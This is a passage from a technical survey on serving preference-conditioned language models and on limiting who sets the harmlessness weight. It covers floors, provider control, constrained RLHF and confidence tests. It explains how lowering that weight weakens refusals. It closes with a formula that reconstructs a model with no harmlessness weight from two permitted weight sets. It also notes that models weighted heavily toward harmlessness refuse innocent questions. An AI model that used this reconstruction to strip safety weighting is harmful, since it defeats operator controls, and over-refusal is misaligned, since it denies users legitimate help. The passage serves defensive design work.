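The closest match to a Panacea layer in current serving research is VeRA, in which all adapters share two frozen random matrices and differ only in short lists of scaling numbers. Walker and Baraniuk (2026) built *Scute*, a server that keeps those lists separate, so it reads the shared matrices once per step however many VeRA users are in the batch. Converting each VeRA adapter to ordinary LoRA would give every user a private copy of the matrices. With 64 to 1,024 adapters of VeRA and another scaling method on one GPU, Scute handled 1.5 to at least 2.5 times as many requests per second as were handled using the converted versions.

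Panacea can be converted the same way, by multiplying Σ into U, but each weighting would then need its own adapter of about 25 million numbers. A thousand weightings would take up 50 gigabytes.

*Compress then Serve* (Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the same structure as Panacea by compressing adapters that were trained separately. It approximates each of up to 1,000 adapters as UΣᵢVᵀ, where a group of adapters shares U and V and each adapter keeps its own small matrix Σᵢ. With more than 1,000 adapters, its server kept 80% of the throughput of a single adapter and was 1.6 times as fast as the standard engine, vLLM. The speed test used random adapters and only ten output tokens per request, so it gives little evidence about long answers. Panacea has this structure from the start and needs no approximation, so it should be at least as easy to serve, but neither paper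 tested this.

Designs that generate a different adapter for each λ depend on general multi-adapter servers. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 of these systems. Among the 47 that state a number, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and ten systems reported a test with 1,000 or more. A grid of 11 or 66 weightings is therefore well within what researchers have tried. Twenty-seven papers call their baseline "vLLM", but the name covers at least five set-ups, and Kliukovkin concludes that the reported speed-ups can't be ranked.

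*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that adapters of different ranks slow each other down when they share a server. Preference-conditioned models avoid this common problem because every user's adapter has the same rank.

Software support is still uneven. Walker and Baraniuk report that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines, reject most adapters that aren't ordinary LoRA. In llama.cpp, each request can specify an adapter and its scale, which is close to what LambdaMix needs, but llama.cpp doesn't batch requests with different settings.

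Changing the model's weights also limits how much computation the server can reuse. Servers normally save the model's intermediate results for text it has already read, such as a long system prompt. Results computed under one adapter are generally invalid under another, so each preference weighting needs its own saved copy. If a user changes the weighting halfway through a conversation, the server has to process the whole conversation again. Stating the weighting at the end of the prompt instead avoids this, because the results saved for the earlier text remain valid.

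### Who gets to set the weights?

Karouzos and Aletras warn in their ethics statement that a user who can set the harmlessness weight to zero can weaken the model's refusals. They advise developers to test the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restrict them where needed.

One safeguard is to restrict who controls λ. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that follows written safety rules in its system prompt, such as a game studio's rules allowing blood but not severed limbs. Only authorised people, such as the studio's safety experts, may submit rules. The provider reviews the rules and edits them if necessary, and ordinary users see only the resulting model. The same arrangement would let the homework service choose λ without letting its teenage users change it. But λ is much less precise than written rules, because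 lowering a single harmlessness weight to permit violent scenes in a game also lowers it for fraud and weapons.

The provider can also adjust the setting during use. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests safety adapters whose strength the provider can raise for a suspicious session without retraining the model. Raising the strength improved defence against attacks but somewhat reduced compliance with harmless requests. An operator could similarly raise the harmlessness weight for a flagged conversation, though the server would then have to reprocess the text so far.

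### A minimum weight on harmlessness

The obvious limit on users is a floor. If ℓ is the minimum harmlessness weight and the user's slider runs from u = 0 to 1, the server can set

λ_harmless = ℓ + (1 − ℓ)u

With ℓ = 0.3, the lowest setting gives λ = (0.7, 0.3). The server must also reject negative weights and weights that don't sum to one. Otherwise a request for (1.5, −0.5) would subtract LambdaMix's harmlessness adapter instead of switching it off.

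A floor on the harmlessness weight limits which weights users can request, but its effect on the answers depends on the model. The Panacea model that explained how cars get stolen had 75% of the weight on harmlessness, so even a floor of 0.75 would have allowed that answer. A very high floor also has a drawback, since some models trained to prioritise harmlessness refuse innocent questions.

With a KL penalty, raising the harmlessness weight can make even a perfectly trained model less safe on average. Without the penalty, this can't happen, because if two models are each optimal for their own weighting, the one with more weight on harmlessness scores at least as high on it. Suppose a prompt has two responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (2, 1) and (0, 0), the starting model is equally likely to give either, and the penalty coefficient β is 1. With all the weight on helpfulness,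 the best policy gives the first response 88% of the time. With all the weight on harmlessness, the reward is smaller relative to the penalty, so the best policy gives that response only 73% of the time. Average harmlessness therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.73. This happens because the two goals agree on this prompt, so it is less of a worry where they conflict.

Individual answers are less predictable than averages. Because of the reversal in the marketing example, a minimum harmlessness weight of 0.5 would have blocked the price-anchoring answer, which scored 7.8 for harmlessness, and allowed the scarcity answer, which scored 5.8. Yet on the same model, average harmlessness over 1,354 test prompts never fell when the harmlessness weight rose. A noisy scorer may explain part of this gap, but an operator who looked only at the averages would have missed it.

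### Testing the permitted settings

A developer could set a limit on measured harm instead of on the weight. *Safe RLHF* does this during training by maximising helpfulness while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a threshold. In effect, it maximises reward minus ν times the harm score, adjusting ν as it trains. A ν of 4 corresponds to λ = (0.2, 0.8), so adjusting ν finds the harmlessness weight that meets the limit, and the developer doesn't have to guess it.

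However, the limit applies only to the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, and anything above zero is unsafe, the average of −2.5 passes although the second response is unsafe. One of their test models met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. They fix this by counting negative costs as zero, so that very safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. The average in the example is then 2.5, so it fails.

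Test results are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts kept out of training. They compute an upper bound on the true average cost,

upper bound = average + t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of test responses and t depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model at all.

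Suppose one weighting has an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4 over 400 responses. At a 5% risk of error, t is about 1.65 and the upper bound is −0.17, so the weighting passes. But a preference-conditioned model needs a test for every permitted weighting, and with ten weightings the risk of wrongly passing at least one could reach 50%. To keep the total risk at 5%, each test must have an error risk of 0.5%. Then t is about 2.59, the upper bound is 0.02, and the same weighting narrowly fails. Offering users more settings therefore requires more test data or a larger safety margin. If the server accepts only the tested weightings, there is no need to assume that the model behaves smoothly between them.

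Passing such a test is evidence about the average cost that one learned cost model assigns to responses on similar prompts. That model can be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows that training on comparisons can give a safe response an unsafe score merely because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. The test also doesn't cover prompts that attackers design to get around refusals. Operators would still need to try such prompts at each permitted setting, especially the lowest harmlessness weight, and check individual answers.

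All these limits assume that users can't get hold of the weights. In Panacea, LambdaMix and full CLP with a fixed KL setting, the weights move in a straight line as λ changes, so two permitted versions are enough to reconstruct a forbidden one. With a floor of 0.3, anyone who has the merged weights at (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 1) can compute

W(1, 0) = [W(0.7, 0.3) − 0.3 × W(0, 1)] / 0.7

and recover, apart from rounding errors, the model with no weight on harmlessness.
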